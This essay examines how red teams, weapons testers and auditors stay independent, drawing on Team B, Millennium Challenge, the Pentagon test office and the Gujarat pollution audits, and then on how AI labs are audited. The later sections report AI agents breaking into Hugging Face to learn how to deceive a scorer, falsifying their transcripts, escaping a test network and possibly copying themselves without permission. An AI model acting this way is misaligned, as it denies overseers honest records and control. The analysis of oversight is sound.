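Some officers doubt that a person could approve each shot. In 2021 General John Murray, who then led the US Army's modernisation command, asked whether a person could make a hundred separate decisions during an attack by a swarm of drones. In a hypothetical attack by 100 drones flying at 30 metres per second from one kilometre away, the drones would arrive in about 33 seconds. An operator who needs three seconds for each decision could approve 11 shots, and the other 89 drones would get through. One approval for the whole swarm would be fast enough, but the operator could not then spare a friendly aircraft flying among the drones.

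Mary Cummings, an engineering professor and former Navy fighter pilot, went further in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), arguing that people make poor decisions under such pressure, so a human in the loop can give false comfort. She would rather have people test a weapon rigorously and certify that it is reliable enough before anyone uses it. Her argument suits a military that wants faster weapons, and it would create work for engineers who test them. It also fits the record of the Patriot missile crews, who approved attacks on misidentified targets. But testers cannot foresee everything an enemy will try, a weakness David Parnas also found in Star Wars.

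In early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about who should set the limits on military use of Claude. Anthropic, which had a contract worth up to $200 million, refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. By late February, according to *AI 157 Burn the Boats*, the Pentagon was close to taking one of two extreme measures. It would either declare Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain, which would push defence contractors to drop the company, or compel Anthropic's cooperation under a law for national emergencies.

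Amodei argued that current models were not reliable enough to control weapons without human involvement. Companies seldom tell a large customer that their product is not good enough for the job, and Anthropic risked a $200 million contract by doing so, which makes this claim more credible than its general warnings about the future. Still, the contract was worth only about 1.4% of Anthropic's annualized revenue at the time, which was $14 billion, and the refusal appealed to other customers. Within days of the final break, Claude was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. The supply-chain label threatened much larger losses, because many of Anthropic's customers also work for the military.

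The Pentagon replied that it did not want weapons that operate without human involvement, but that a private supplier should not be able to veto lawful military operations. It stood to keep its freedom of action. Its refusal to accept a ban on such weapons in the contract weakens its assurance, because a ban would have restricted it little if it had no use for them. But it could have refused on principle, since a military that accepts one supplier's restriction may have to accept others, and may find in a crisis that it and the supplier interpret those restrictions differently.

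On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the supply-chain label. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked these measures, finding that the government had probably punished the company for publicly criticising it. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate supply-chain designation, made under another law, while it considered Anthropic's challenge. These decisions concerned the government's treatment of a supplier, so the judges did not have to decide whether Claude could safely choose targets or whether a person watching it could intervene in time.

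### Does a warning against one's own interest deserve extra belief?

Courts often admit second-hand statements they would otherwise exclude if the statements damage the speaker, because people seldom invent things that hurt them. Many readers apply the same reasoning to AI and conclude that it must be dangerous if even the people selling it say so, but the reasoning works only if the warning hurts the sellers.

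Suppose that a reader thinks a technology is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and that a chief executive would warn about a dangerous one 80% of the time. If a warning would hurt the company, the executive might warn about a safe technology only 10% of the time. A warning then raises the reader's belief in the danger from 50% to 89% (80 in 90). If warnings attract investors, the executive might warn about a safe technology 60% of the time, and a warning raises the reader's belief only to 57% (80 in 140). These percentages are invented, but they show that a warning can be much weaker evidence of danger when the company benefits from it.

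Warnings can benefit those who issue them. They can impress investors, as critics of Anthropic and OpenAI allege, and bring donations to safety groups. They can also lead to rules that burden competitors. In June, alongside an essay by Amodei, Anthropic published a proposed law on testing advanced models and promised substantial financial backing for its policy proposals. Critics call this regulatory capture, meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. The employees' statement drew the same objection, along with the complaint that the companies could stop the work without waiting for the US government.

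A single speech may contain some claims that help the speaker and others that hurt. Saying "Our models will soon be able to take over the internet" advertises the models' power, and saying "AI could endanger humanity" spreads the blame over the whole industry. Admitting "Our monitoring failed to flag the attack" could bring lawsuits and drive away customers, so that claim deserves more belief. So does Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence.

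A damaging admission loses some of this credit if the speaker could no longer hide the fact. When OpenAI named its own agents as the attackers on 21 July, Hugging Face had already announced the attack and was investigating it, so staying silent might soon have embarrassed OpenAI more than admitting it. The June alert is different because OpenAI reported it before anyone else did, though it knew by then that outside investigators were examining the incident. Anthropic disclosed its first three break-ins about nine days after OpenAI's statement, when admitting them no longer made it look like the only careless company.

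Better evidence would come from comparing what speakers say in public with what they say and do elsewhere:

| Evidence | If the speaker mainly believes the warning | If the speaker mainly wants the benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Internal messages and forecasts | As worried as the public statements | Calmer than the public statements |
| Action without rivals | Stops or delays valuable work alone | Acts alone only where it costs little |
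| Proposed laws | Supports some that would hurt the company | Supports those that it already satisfies |
| Different audiences | Gives customers and officials the same account | Reassures customers and alarms officials |
| The company's own failures | Discloses them before outsiders find out | Waits until outsiders reveal them |

The public has only part of this evidence, and it is mixed. OpenAI paused training twice within three months, which must have set it back, but both pauses followed escapes that would have embarrassed any company. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Outsiders could check this claim if the company published the amounts and the alternatives it rejected. Internal messages would help most. Boeing's revealed what the company knew about its test pilot's slow response, but investigators obtained them only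 after two aircraft had crashed.

A company that sells shares to the public must also list the risks to its business in a prospectus, and investors can sue if it leaves out an important one. This makes a prospectus better evidence than an essay, but the company's lawyers tend to include every danger they can think of, so a sentence about losing control of AI would reveal little. An account of which tests the company had failed, and how much it planned to spend on fixing the causes, would be harder to write for show.

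Amodei's forecast about the internet can in principle be checked, since his 6 to 12 months end between March and September 2027, but he wrote only that a swarm "could be capable" of a takeover. If no takeover happens, he can say that precautions worked or that nobody released a swarm with the wrong aims, and his critics can say that the danger was never real. To settle the matter, somebody would have to build a large closed network of ordinary computers, let a current swarm attack it, and measure how many machines the agents could seize and how long defenders took to recover them. The network would need to be more securely isolated than OpenAI's, because the Hugging Face agents escaped from a test of roughly this kind.

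## Have red teams and independent testers corrected such bias in the past?

An organisation that doubts its own judgement can appoint people to challenge it. A red team attacks a plan, system or claim to find its weaknesses, for example by playing the enemy in a war game or arguing the opposite case. Independent testers and auditors do more routine checks, such as whether a weapon works or a factory keeps to a limit. The US military has long used both. The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers to the defence secretary, called the Pentagon's record with red teams "mixed at best" in *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003).

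### What a red team needs

A red team needs freedom to choose its attack, because otherwise it tests only the dangers the organiser has thought of. It also needs access to details of its target. Its members need protection, since an engineer will hesitate to contradict a chief engineer they will soon work for again. Somebody senior has to consider the findings and be able to act on them. The Defense Science Board added that a red team can get so close to the people it challenges that it adopts their views, or stay so distant that those people ignore it. It also observed that the organisations that most need red teams are often the most hostile to criticism.

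The board's best example is a Navy programme that has looked for weaknesses in American missile submarines since the early 1970s. Its staff have steady funding and detailed access, and they answer to a senior official outside the submarine programme who can order changes. Because the work is secret, outsiders mostly have to rely on the board's account of its success.

Red teaming was less clearly successful in missile defence. David Parnas had objected that the designers of Star Wars could not know which decoys an enemy would use. In the 1990s the organisation that ran the programme began asking small groups of young engineers, who had no classified information, to invent some. The engineers built several countermeasures and demonstrated some in flight. They were free to attack the system, but apparently nobody had to respond to their findings, and the board could not tell whether their work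 had much effect on the programme.

### Team B

In 1975 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board called for an outside check on the CIA's estimates of Soviet military strength. According to *Remembering Team B*, an account on the advocacy website Militarist Monitor, the board's more hawkish members led this effort, including Edward Teller and John Foster, both former directors of the nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore. George H. W. Bush, who became director of the CIA in 1976, agreed to an experiment in which government analysts wrote their usual estimate and outsiders known as Team B wrote a competing one from the same secret evidence.

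The organisers deliberately chose outsiders who already took a gloomier view of Soviet intentions than the CIA did, and Team B concluded that the CIA had underestimated the threat. It forecast that the Soviet Union would have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but the actual number was 235, according to the Los Angeles Times' *It's Time to Bench 'Team B'*. Team B also suspected that Soviet engineers were working on a secret submarine technology, but found no evidence of it. The Center for American Progress' *It's Time to Bench Team B*, a fuller version of the same article, reports that Team B suggested the technology might already be in use because it seemed to have evaded detection. By that reasoning, either finding the technology or failing to find it would have confirmed the suspicion.

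Defenders of the exercise point out that the CIA did need criticism. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) credits Team B with exposing several bad habits, such as assuming that Soviet leaders thought like American ones. Team B also objected that the CIA had once estimated Soviet military spending at half its real value and still relied on that figure. The dispute also predated the hawks' campaign. *Breaking the ONE* (2022), a history of the estimates, traces it to 1960 and notes that an earlier director had abolished the office that wrote them.

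Team B's organisers could also say that outsiders who agreed with the CIA would have been useless as challengers. That is a good reason to appoint an advocate for the other side, but it doesn't justify treating the advocate's conclusions as a corrected estimate. The organisers chose the team's members much as the hypothetical campaign group chose its engineers, when it hired only the three most pessimistic. A team chosen for its optimism and given the same evidence would have shown how much of the difference came from the selection.

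Such a team might also have been closer to the truth. A 1989 CIA review concluded that the agency had substantially overestimated the Soviet threat every year from 1974 to 1986. Team B cannot have caused the overestimates of 1974 and 1975, which predate it, so it was right that the CIA's estimates were wrong. But it may have made the error larger by pushing some of the later estimates upwards.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded in 1978 that the selection had produced a flawed mix of political views. Bush was similarly critical of the method. The encyclopedia article *Team B* quotes him as saying that the method "lends itself to manipulation for purposes other than estimative accuracy". He had approved the experiment, so he had little to gain from criticising it.

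Team B had nearly everything that the Defense Science Board later recommended, including freedom, access to secret evidence, powerful sponsors and the attention of the people it criticised. These conditions protect a red team from the organisation it challenges, but they do not correct the red team's own bias.

### Millennium Challenge

In the summer of 2002, Joint Forces Command, which developed new ways of fighting for all the US armed services, held a $250 million war game. The command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* describes how the game involved more than 13,500 service members at 25 locations and combined real and simulated units in the same battle. The American side, Blue, tested the command's own ideas, such as "rapid decisive operations". Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the enemy forces, Red, in the Persian Gulf.

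Van Riper sent his most sensitive orders by courier, and his airfields used lamps to signal to pilots, so Blue had few radio messages to intercept. Faced with an ultimatum that expired on 27 July, he struck first with missiles, aircraft and boats. His Red force defeated the simulated American battle group in ten minutes, according to the National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed U.S. Vulnerability to Low-Tech Warfare* (2024).

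The controllers of the game then reduced the losses. Van Riper described how in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), a Department of Defense report kept secret until 2024. A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience had judged from the simulation that many ships, including major warships, were destroyed or out of action. The controllers counted only four as destroyed, none of them a major warship, and returned many of the others to full operation. They based their figure on the "minimal ships needed to enable Blue JTF [joint task force] to continue the exercise".

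From 29 July the exercise director gave orders directly to Van Riper's staff, and Red lost most of its freedom:

- Controllers told Red to switch on some of its air defences so that Blue could destroy them, and planned to switch off any that survived.
- Under one version of the night-time rules, Blue could start a fight but Red could not.
- Blue could not gather enough force to attack four islands, so the controllers had Red's troops on two of them surrender.
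- Blue could not find Red's commander, so from 5 August the controllers scripted his location each day until his planned death on 9 August.

Van Riper was defending his own performance, and any losing or frustrated commander might complain, as he did, about being overruled. But he rated several of the restrictions as having only a minor effect on the results, and reported that the naval expert had taken one cruiser off the list of losses after finding a fault in the simulation. He also acknowledged that Red might have had too many troops on the islands because the computer had misjudged earlier fighting.

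General William Kernan, who led Joint Forces Command, gave the organisers' defence in the Department of Defense's *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). He said Red could think freely, but no exercise can be unconstrained. Congress had required live troops as well as simulation, and the services could lend some equipment only briefly because they needed it for real operations. A computer can be reset in moments, but paratroopers who have come to practise a landing cannot wait for a commander to win the air battle first.

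The controllers had good reason to refloat the ships. Laboratories reset their equipment after a trial, and sending 13,500 people home after a few days would have wasted their training. But the controllers could have recorded the first battle as a defeat and started a second one. They had no comparable reason to draw conclusions about Blue's ideas from events they had scripted. Kernan did not mention the lost ships in his opening statement, and the command's final report called the exercise its "most extensive and realistic assessment" yet. The Defense Science Board thought the exercise was more a demonstration than an experiment.

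Kernan said that only two of the command's four main ideas were ready to go forward, and that one of the best known, "effects-based operations", needed more work. He could therefore accept some unwelcome findings. However, Anderson and Dilegge (2015) judge in *Six Rules for Wargaming* that the command's credibility never recovered. Gary Anderson had served on the red team, so he was not a neutral observer, but the Pentagon had closed the command by 2015.

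The Japanese navy had rigged a war game in a similar way in May 1942, a month before the Battle of Midway. The Defense Science Board recounts that the admiral in charge overruled the umpires when they ruled against Japan. Somebody asked what the Japanese carriers would do if American carriers appeared on their flank, and got a vague answer. At Midway, American carriers did appear on their flank, and Japan lost.

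### The Pentagon's test office

Congress tried to make weapons testing less dependent on the military services in 1983, when it created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. It was concerned that the services were not testing their weapons adequately and that it was not getting the information it needed, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025). In an operational test, troops use a weapon in realistic conditions to find out whether it is useful in combat, not just whether it meets its specification. The services still carry out most of the tests, but the office approves the test plans for major weapons, examines the results and reports separately to the defence secretary and Congress.

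In 2000 the Navy's testers and the test office disagreed about the Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. The Navy's testers found it effective and suitable for use from land. The test office looked at the same trials and agreed that it was effective, but reported in November that it was not suitable, because it broke down too often and was too hard to maintain. In December an Osprey crashed after a hydraulic leak and a software fault, killing four Marines. The crash involved the kind of unreliability that the office had described, though one crash cannot prove which testers were right. The Pentagon grounded the aircraft and did not approve full production until 2005.

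The office has also given a less favourable assessment than the Air Force. In August 2016 the Air Force declared its first F-35 fighters ready for combat. A week later the office's director, Michael Gilmore, warned in a memo that the programme was on course to fall short of the full capability the Pentagon was paying for. Both statements could be true, because the Air Force had declared only an early version ready, but a member of Congress who heard only from the Air Force would have had too favourable an impression. The office could not reverse the declaration. By law, a major weapon cannot enter full production until the office has reported on it, but the Pentagon may go ahead even if the report is unfavourable.

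The office also has a stake, since more testing means more work and a larger budget. In May 2025, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff from 94 people to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, and ended its contractor support, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). He wrote in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that slowed the delivery of weapons to troops. The Pentagon expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year.

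The loss of contractors may matter more than the loss of staff. Even if each of the 48 staff posts had cost $250,000 a year (an invented but generous figure), they would account for $12 million, or 4%, of the saving. The Project On Government Oversight's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* reports that contractors had filled gaps in the staff's expertise.

Hegseth put Carroll Quade temporarily in charge of the office. Quade knew the subject well, but he came from the Navy, one of the services the office is supposed to check, where he was deputy for test and evaluation. A Pentagon spokesman quoted by DefenseScoop presented the reorganisation as a sign of greater trust in those who use the weapons. Trust is reasonable where a service has a good record, but Congress created the office because it did not want to rely on the services' word.

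Critics and former officials disagree about how much harm the cuts will do. Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (2025) reports that Senator Warren and Representative Donald Norcross called them dangerous and said they put oversight of about $74.5 billion at risk. In Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025), former officials thought the office's second opinions might get worse but that safety might not suffer, since the services would go on testing. The office has since dropped some programmes from its oversight list, including the Army's new assault aircraft, which is due to replace some of its Black Hawk helicopters. If it had kept the whole list, each remaining employee would have had about twice as many programmes to follow.

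Nobody appears to have measured how the cuts affected weapons that use AI. The office had issued a manual on testing such systems in December 2024, five months before the cuts. These systems probably need more of its attention than conventional weapons do, because a software update can change how they behave and make earlier results out of date. Testers also have to find out whether crews can recognise the system's mistakes, which takes realistic trials with ordinary operators. Such trials might have helped the Patriot crews of 2003. A smaller office can check fewer trials. The services may still run them well on their own, but the public would find it hard to tell whether they do.

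### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Military cases show how reviewers can fail, but each involves many causes. The best evidence on what makes reviewers more truthful comes from an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required highly polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measured the plants' emissions three times a year and reported to the regulator. The rules already contained safeguards. For example, an auditor could not work for the same plant for more than three years in a row and could lose its licence for a false report.

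The plants still chose and paid their auditors. They paid an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. They studied 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and assigned about half of them at random to the new system, which had four parts:

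- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, about $900, from a central fund.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

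The researchers also had the colleges repeat readings at some plants under the old system, without telling the auditors beforehand. Auditors there had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but the colleges found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system reported about 85% of readings as within the limit, whereas the colleges found that 56% were. This gap of 29 percentage points measures false reporting, and the new system reduced it by 23 points, or about 80%. Auditing firms that worked under both systems at the same time also reported more violations at the plants in the new one, so the improvement did not come from finding more honest auditors.

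Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, surveyors found that average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at the others. This estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants, and capping the highest 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. Water pollution accounted for most of the fall, while the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300.

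The researchers designed the reform they were evaluating, so they had a stake in its success. Random assignment makes it hard for that stake to influence the result, but the colleges that repeated the auditors' readings also carried out most of the final survey. The experiment lasted only two years, and with more time the auditors might have found ways to collude with the people checking them.

Many of the Gujarat auditors were apparently inventing numbers, which is cruder than the motivated reasoning of an engineer who discards inconvenient trials. The experiment still supports the prediction by Moore, Tetlock and colleagues that auditors become stricter when clients no longer choose and pay them. But it cannot show that this change alone would have been enough, because the plants in the new system got all its parts together. Auditors reported sharply higher pollution levels when the accuracy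 bonus began in the second year, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own.

### Who selects, pays, rechecks and acts

| Case | Who chose the reviewers | Who paid them | Who rechecked their work | Who could act on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team B | Officials, for their known views | The government | A Senate committee, two years later | The CIA |
| Millennium Challenge | The command testing its own ideas | The same command | The command's own controllers | The same command |
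| Pentagon test office | The president, with the Senate's consent | The Pentagon | Congress and its auditors, occasionally | The Pentagon and Congress |
| Gujarat reform | Researchers, at random | A central fund | Engineering colleges, without warning | The state regulator |

Testers sometimes criticise the organisation that pays them. The most important question about their pay is whether it lets someone who dislikes a finding stop it. The Pentagon paid the test office's staff when they contradicted the Navy about the Osprey, but neither the Navy nor the aircraft's manufacturer could dismiss them. The Boeing employees who certified the 737 MAX on the regulator's behalf had no such protection from their employer.

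Choosing reviewers at random prevents an organisation from picking lenient ones and its critics from picking harsh ones. It requires enough competent people to choose from. Gujarat had dozens of licensed auditing firms, but very few people in 1976 could have assessed secret evidence about Soviet missiles. When so few people are qualified, the organiser can at least appoint reviewers with opposing views and publish how it chose them.

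Rechecking a sample works well when the reviewer makes many similar judgements. If an auditor falsifies ten readings and each has a 20% chance of being rechecked, the chance that at least one is rechecked is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. A single false claim has only a 20% chance of being rechecked, so a rare but important judgement, such as whether to put a new weapon into production, needs a recheck every time. Rechecking also requires something to measure again. The colleges could take another sample of smoke, but once the controllers of Millennium Challenge had changed the rules, a reviewer could recheck the first battle only from the records the controllers had kept.

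Even when reports were truthful, plants changed their behaviour only where the regulator was likely to punish them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. The dirtiest plants cut their pollution the most, while plants just over the limit hardly changed. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could have been chance.

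## Who checks AI companies' claims now, and how independent are they?

AI companies mostly choose their own reviewers, as Gujarat's polluting plants did before researchers assigned auditors to them at random. AI companies also decide how much a reviewer sees. Anyone can test a released model by becoming a customer, but outsiders need the company's permission to examine an unreleased model or how the company supervises its own agents.

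### The present arrangements

The leading companies have internal red teams and hire outside firms to attack their models. They also invite evaluations from non-profits such as METR, which studies what AI agents can do without supervision, and Apollo Research, which focuses on deception. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test some models before release by agreement with the companies.

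| Reviewer | Who selects it | Who pays | Who grants access | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal red team | The company | The company | The company | The company |
| Hired testing firm | The company | The company | The company | Usually the company, under a confidential contract |
| Non-profit evaluator | The company, by invitation | Donors, sometimes the company | The company | Both, on terms they negotiate |
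| UK or US government institute | The government, with the company's consent | Taxpayers | The company | The institute, within its agreement with the company |
| Evaluator under the EU's Code of Practice | The company | Normally the company | The company | Mainly the company, which also reports to the EU's AI Office |

In every row of the table, the company grants access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that at the start of 2026 most evaluators could only send a model questions and read its answers. They rarely had more than a few weeks, and sometimes only days. Companies often declined to promise that they would not train on the test questions, and such training could make a later model look better than it was. An evaluator that wants access to next year's model also has a reason to soften its criticism of this year's, even if nobody asks it to.

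Some evaluators have since been given more access. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI let METR study the most capable models they used internally, according to URIBurner's summary of the results, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*. In an assessment no customer could have made, METR judged that agents could plausibly start running copies of themselves without permission on a small scale, but could not keep them going if the company tried hard to shut them down.

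The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to a legal duty to allow outside assessment. Signatories must have independent evaluators assess their models if they can find qualified ones. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign can more easily show that they comply with the AI Act. Meta had not signed by January 2026. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both passed in 2025, require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but not to hire an outside auditor. The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own association, recommends outside assessment "where appropriate", which leaves each company to decide when that is.

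### Six days at OpenAI

After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms in unusual detail. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke with nine of its staff. They received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. METR took no payment but received free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

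The review had several limits:

- OpenAI chose the period, 26 June to 13 July. This left out the message boards that agents had been using since May, and their later break-in to OpenAI's own systems.
- OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation and its planned repairs were outside the scope.
- The researchers could not run the unreleased model behind about 95% of the attacking agents, because OpenAI had shut it down. They could read what it had done, but not test whether it would have behaved better under other instructions.
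- OpenAI could remove any confidential information except a general description of the terms. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning.

METR therefore did not examine why OpenAI's staff had let the test continue after the alert of 27 June. That question bears more directly on human oversight than anything the agents did. The arrangement was better on redactions, because METR told readers at the top of the report that OpenAI had not cut anything important without saying so.

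The review corrected OpenAI's account of why its models broke into Hugging Face. In July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that they did it to obtain the solutions to their test. METR found that within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers themselves. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they believed it would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. OpenAI's scorer made no such check. The motive METR described, learning how to deceive a checker, threatens oversight more directly than stealing answers does.

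The researchers also found that some agents had learned to falsify their transcripts, recording one command while running another. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained such entries. The researchers noticed only small trials but could not rule out better-hidden falsifications. As Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, OpenAI had already disclosed the message board at a security conference three weeks earlier.

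METR's report would have been weaker if the researchers had relied on their first visit alone. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR described the gaps, OpenAI invited the researchers back and gave them 1,196 transcripts selected by a simpler rule. The researchers then drew 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript each came from. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. Outsiders can often run a check like this on evidence from a company with a stake in the findings, and it is much more informative than the company's assurance that the evidence is complete.

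Many transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long, so the researchers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two AI models that had taken part in the attack, to read them. The model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code. METR could not rule out that the model had lied. A commenter on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* objected that this method would fail completely if models were conspiring, and a second commenter replied that OpenAI had at least let the researchers return twice. An openly available model running on OpenAI's computers could have served as a second reader, and Hugging Face had used such models in its own investigation.

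METR wants future reviewers to have more power. It has proposed that independent researchers lead or review investigations of serious incidents, run the models involved and analyse their training data (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*).

### Rules for auditors

Brundage and colleagues would replace one-off invitations with regular audits. They define a frontier AI audit as one in which outsiders with deep and secure access to confidential information check a leading developer's safety and security claims and compare its practices with agreed standards. The audit covers the whole company, including models that only its staff use and how managers make safety decisions. Its conclusions lapse when the system changes significantly.

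The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels, based on how much an audit can prove. AAL-1 matches the best current practice, in which auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. AAL-2 requires access to more confidential information and an audit lasting months. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, and only at AAL-4 could auditors rule out that the company had deceived them about something important. The proposal recommends AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced.

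Its rules on independence borrow from financial auditing:

- **Equity:** lead auditors own no shares in the company they audit, and everyone else on the team discloses any they own.
- **Revenue:** an audit firm does not depend heavily on one client. Other professions often set the limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees.
- **Cooling-off:** people wait before moving from a company to its auditor, or the other way. If a long wait would exclude too many experts, a recent employee may do a narrow technical task under somebody else's lead.
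- **Disclosure:** public registers list auditors' financial and advisory ties.

The revenue rule is hard to apply in an industry with so few clients. If a firm audited six AI companies for equal fees and did nothing else, each would supply 16.7% of its income, above both limits. To bring each down to 10%, the firm would have to earn 40% of its income from other clients, not from consulting for the same six. Before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned $25 million from it for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit.

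They also require that the fee not depend on the result, but acknowledge that an auditor may still hope for repeat business. Insurers, a regulator's fund or an industry levy could pay instead. The proposal does not choose between them, because there is little evidence on which works best. Tech Policy Press's *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests a common fund that the companies would pay into and the Frontier Model Forum would help to start. An evaluator would no longer need to please one company, but the companies together could still cut the budget unless outsiders controlled it.

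Several people who helped write the proposal work for evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research, that would gain work if audits became normal. The proposed rules on shares, fees and job changes are more credible than the call for more auditing because they would restrict those same evaluators.

Evaluators have begun to write standards for themselves. METR, Transluce, RAND and five other organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. Its first standard, AEF-1, is a voluntary checklist that evaluators can use to show they had a basic level of independence, access and transparency. To meet it, their pay must not depend on the findings, and they must disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. The checklist makes it easier to see which conditions a review did not meet, but it relies on evaluators to describe their own work honestly.

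### Do the staff understand what AI has built?

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) point out in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that AEF-1 does not require access to the people who develop a system. They consider this a serious gap because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least three-quarters of their new code. A person who approves code without understanding it is unlikely to notice a mistake.

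In a comprehension audit, an independent auditor working inside the company picks a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains a model. The people responsible for it then explain it without help from AI, much as a doctoral student defends a thesis. They must thoroughly understand the design, the process and how the code behaves, and be familiar with the main results. They do not have to explain why the resulting model behaves as it does, since often nobody can. The knowledge can be spread across the team, as long as at least one person understands each important aspect.

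If the team fails the audit, it stops developing that work, and any release that depends on it, until it has fixed the problem, though it can appeal. After repeated failures, the unit loses its authority to release products and must withdraw affected ones. Most other audits end in a report, which managers can ignore.

Bodkin and colleagues support the proposal with an analysis of leading open-source AI projects, which found that the amount of new code has risen while human reviewers write fewer comments per line. The evidence is indirect, because reviewers may also comment less when code improves. Like the rechecks in Gujarat, a small number of random audits should reveal a widespread problem but could easily miss a rare one. Ten audits would have a 97% chance of exposing staff who failed to understand 30% of their projects, but only a 1% chance of including the one dangerous project in a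 thousand.

The audits would test whether overseers are competent, but a team could pass and still be unable to stop an agent in time. A company racing its competitors would also lose days or weeks with each failed audit, so it would have a strong incentive to prefer lenient auditors. The rules on who selects and pays auditors would therefore matter even more than in an ordinary audit.

### The White House accord

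On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the president's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. Each company is to control and monitor its models, have an internal team test whether those controls work, hire an independent external auditor to assess them too, and have independent board members make sure any problems are fixed.

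The accord is voluntary and creates no legal requirements. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other". The accord does improve on OpenAI's earlier safety framework by covering models in training as well as released ones.

The companies agreed on dates with the government's AI task force on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

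| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety monitoring team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent board members meet and check whether the company is keeping its commitments |

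The auditors' work has no deadline, so a company could meet every date before its auditor had found anything. Each company hires its own auditor, and may hire it a month before the company has minimum standards to audit. Auditors could help write the standards during that month, but they would then be judging their own work, as Arthur Andersen did at Enron. The accord had called for external auditors in September, but the companies set the hiring date only four weeks ahead. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January that only a few hundred people worldwide worked full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI. Companies will therefore probably turn to evaluators they already know or to large firms with little experience of AI.

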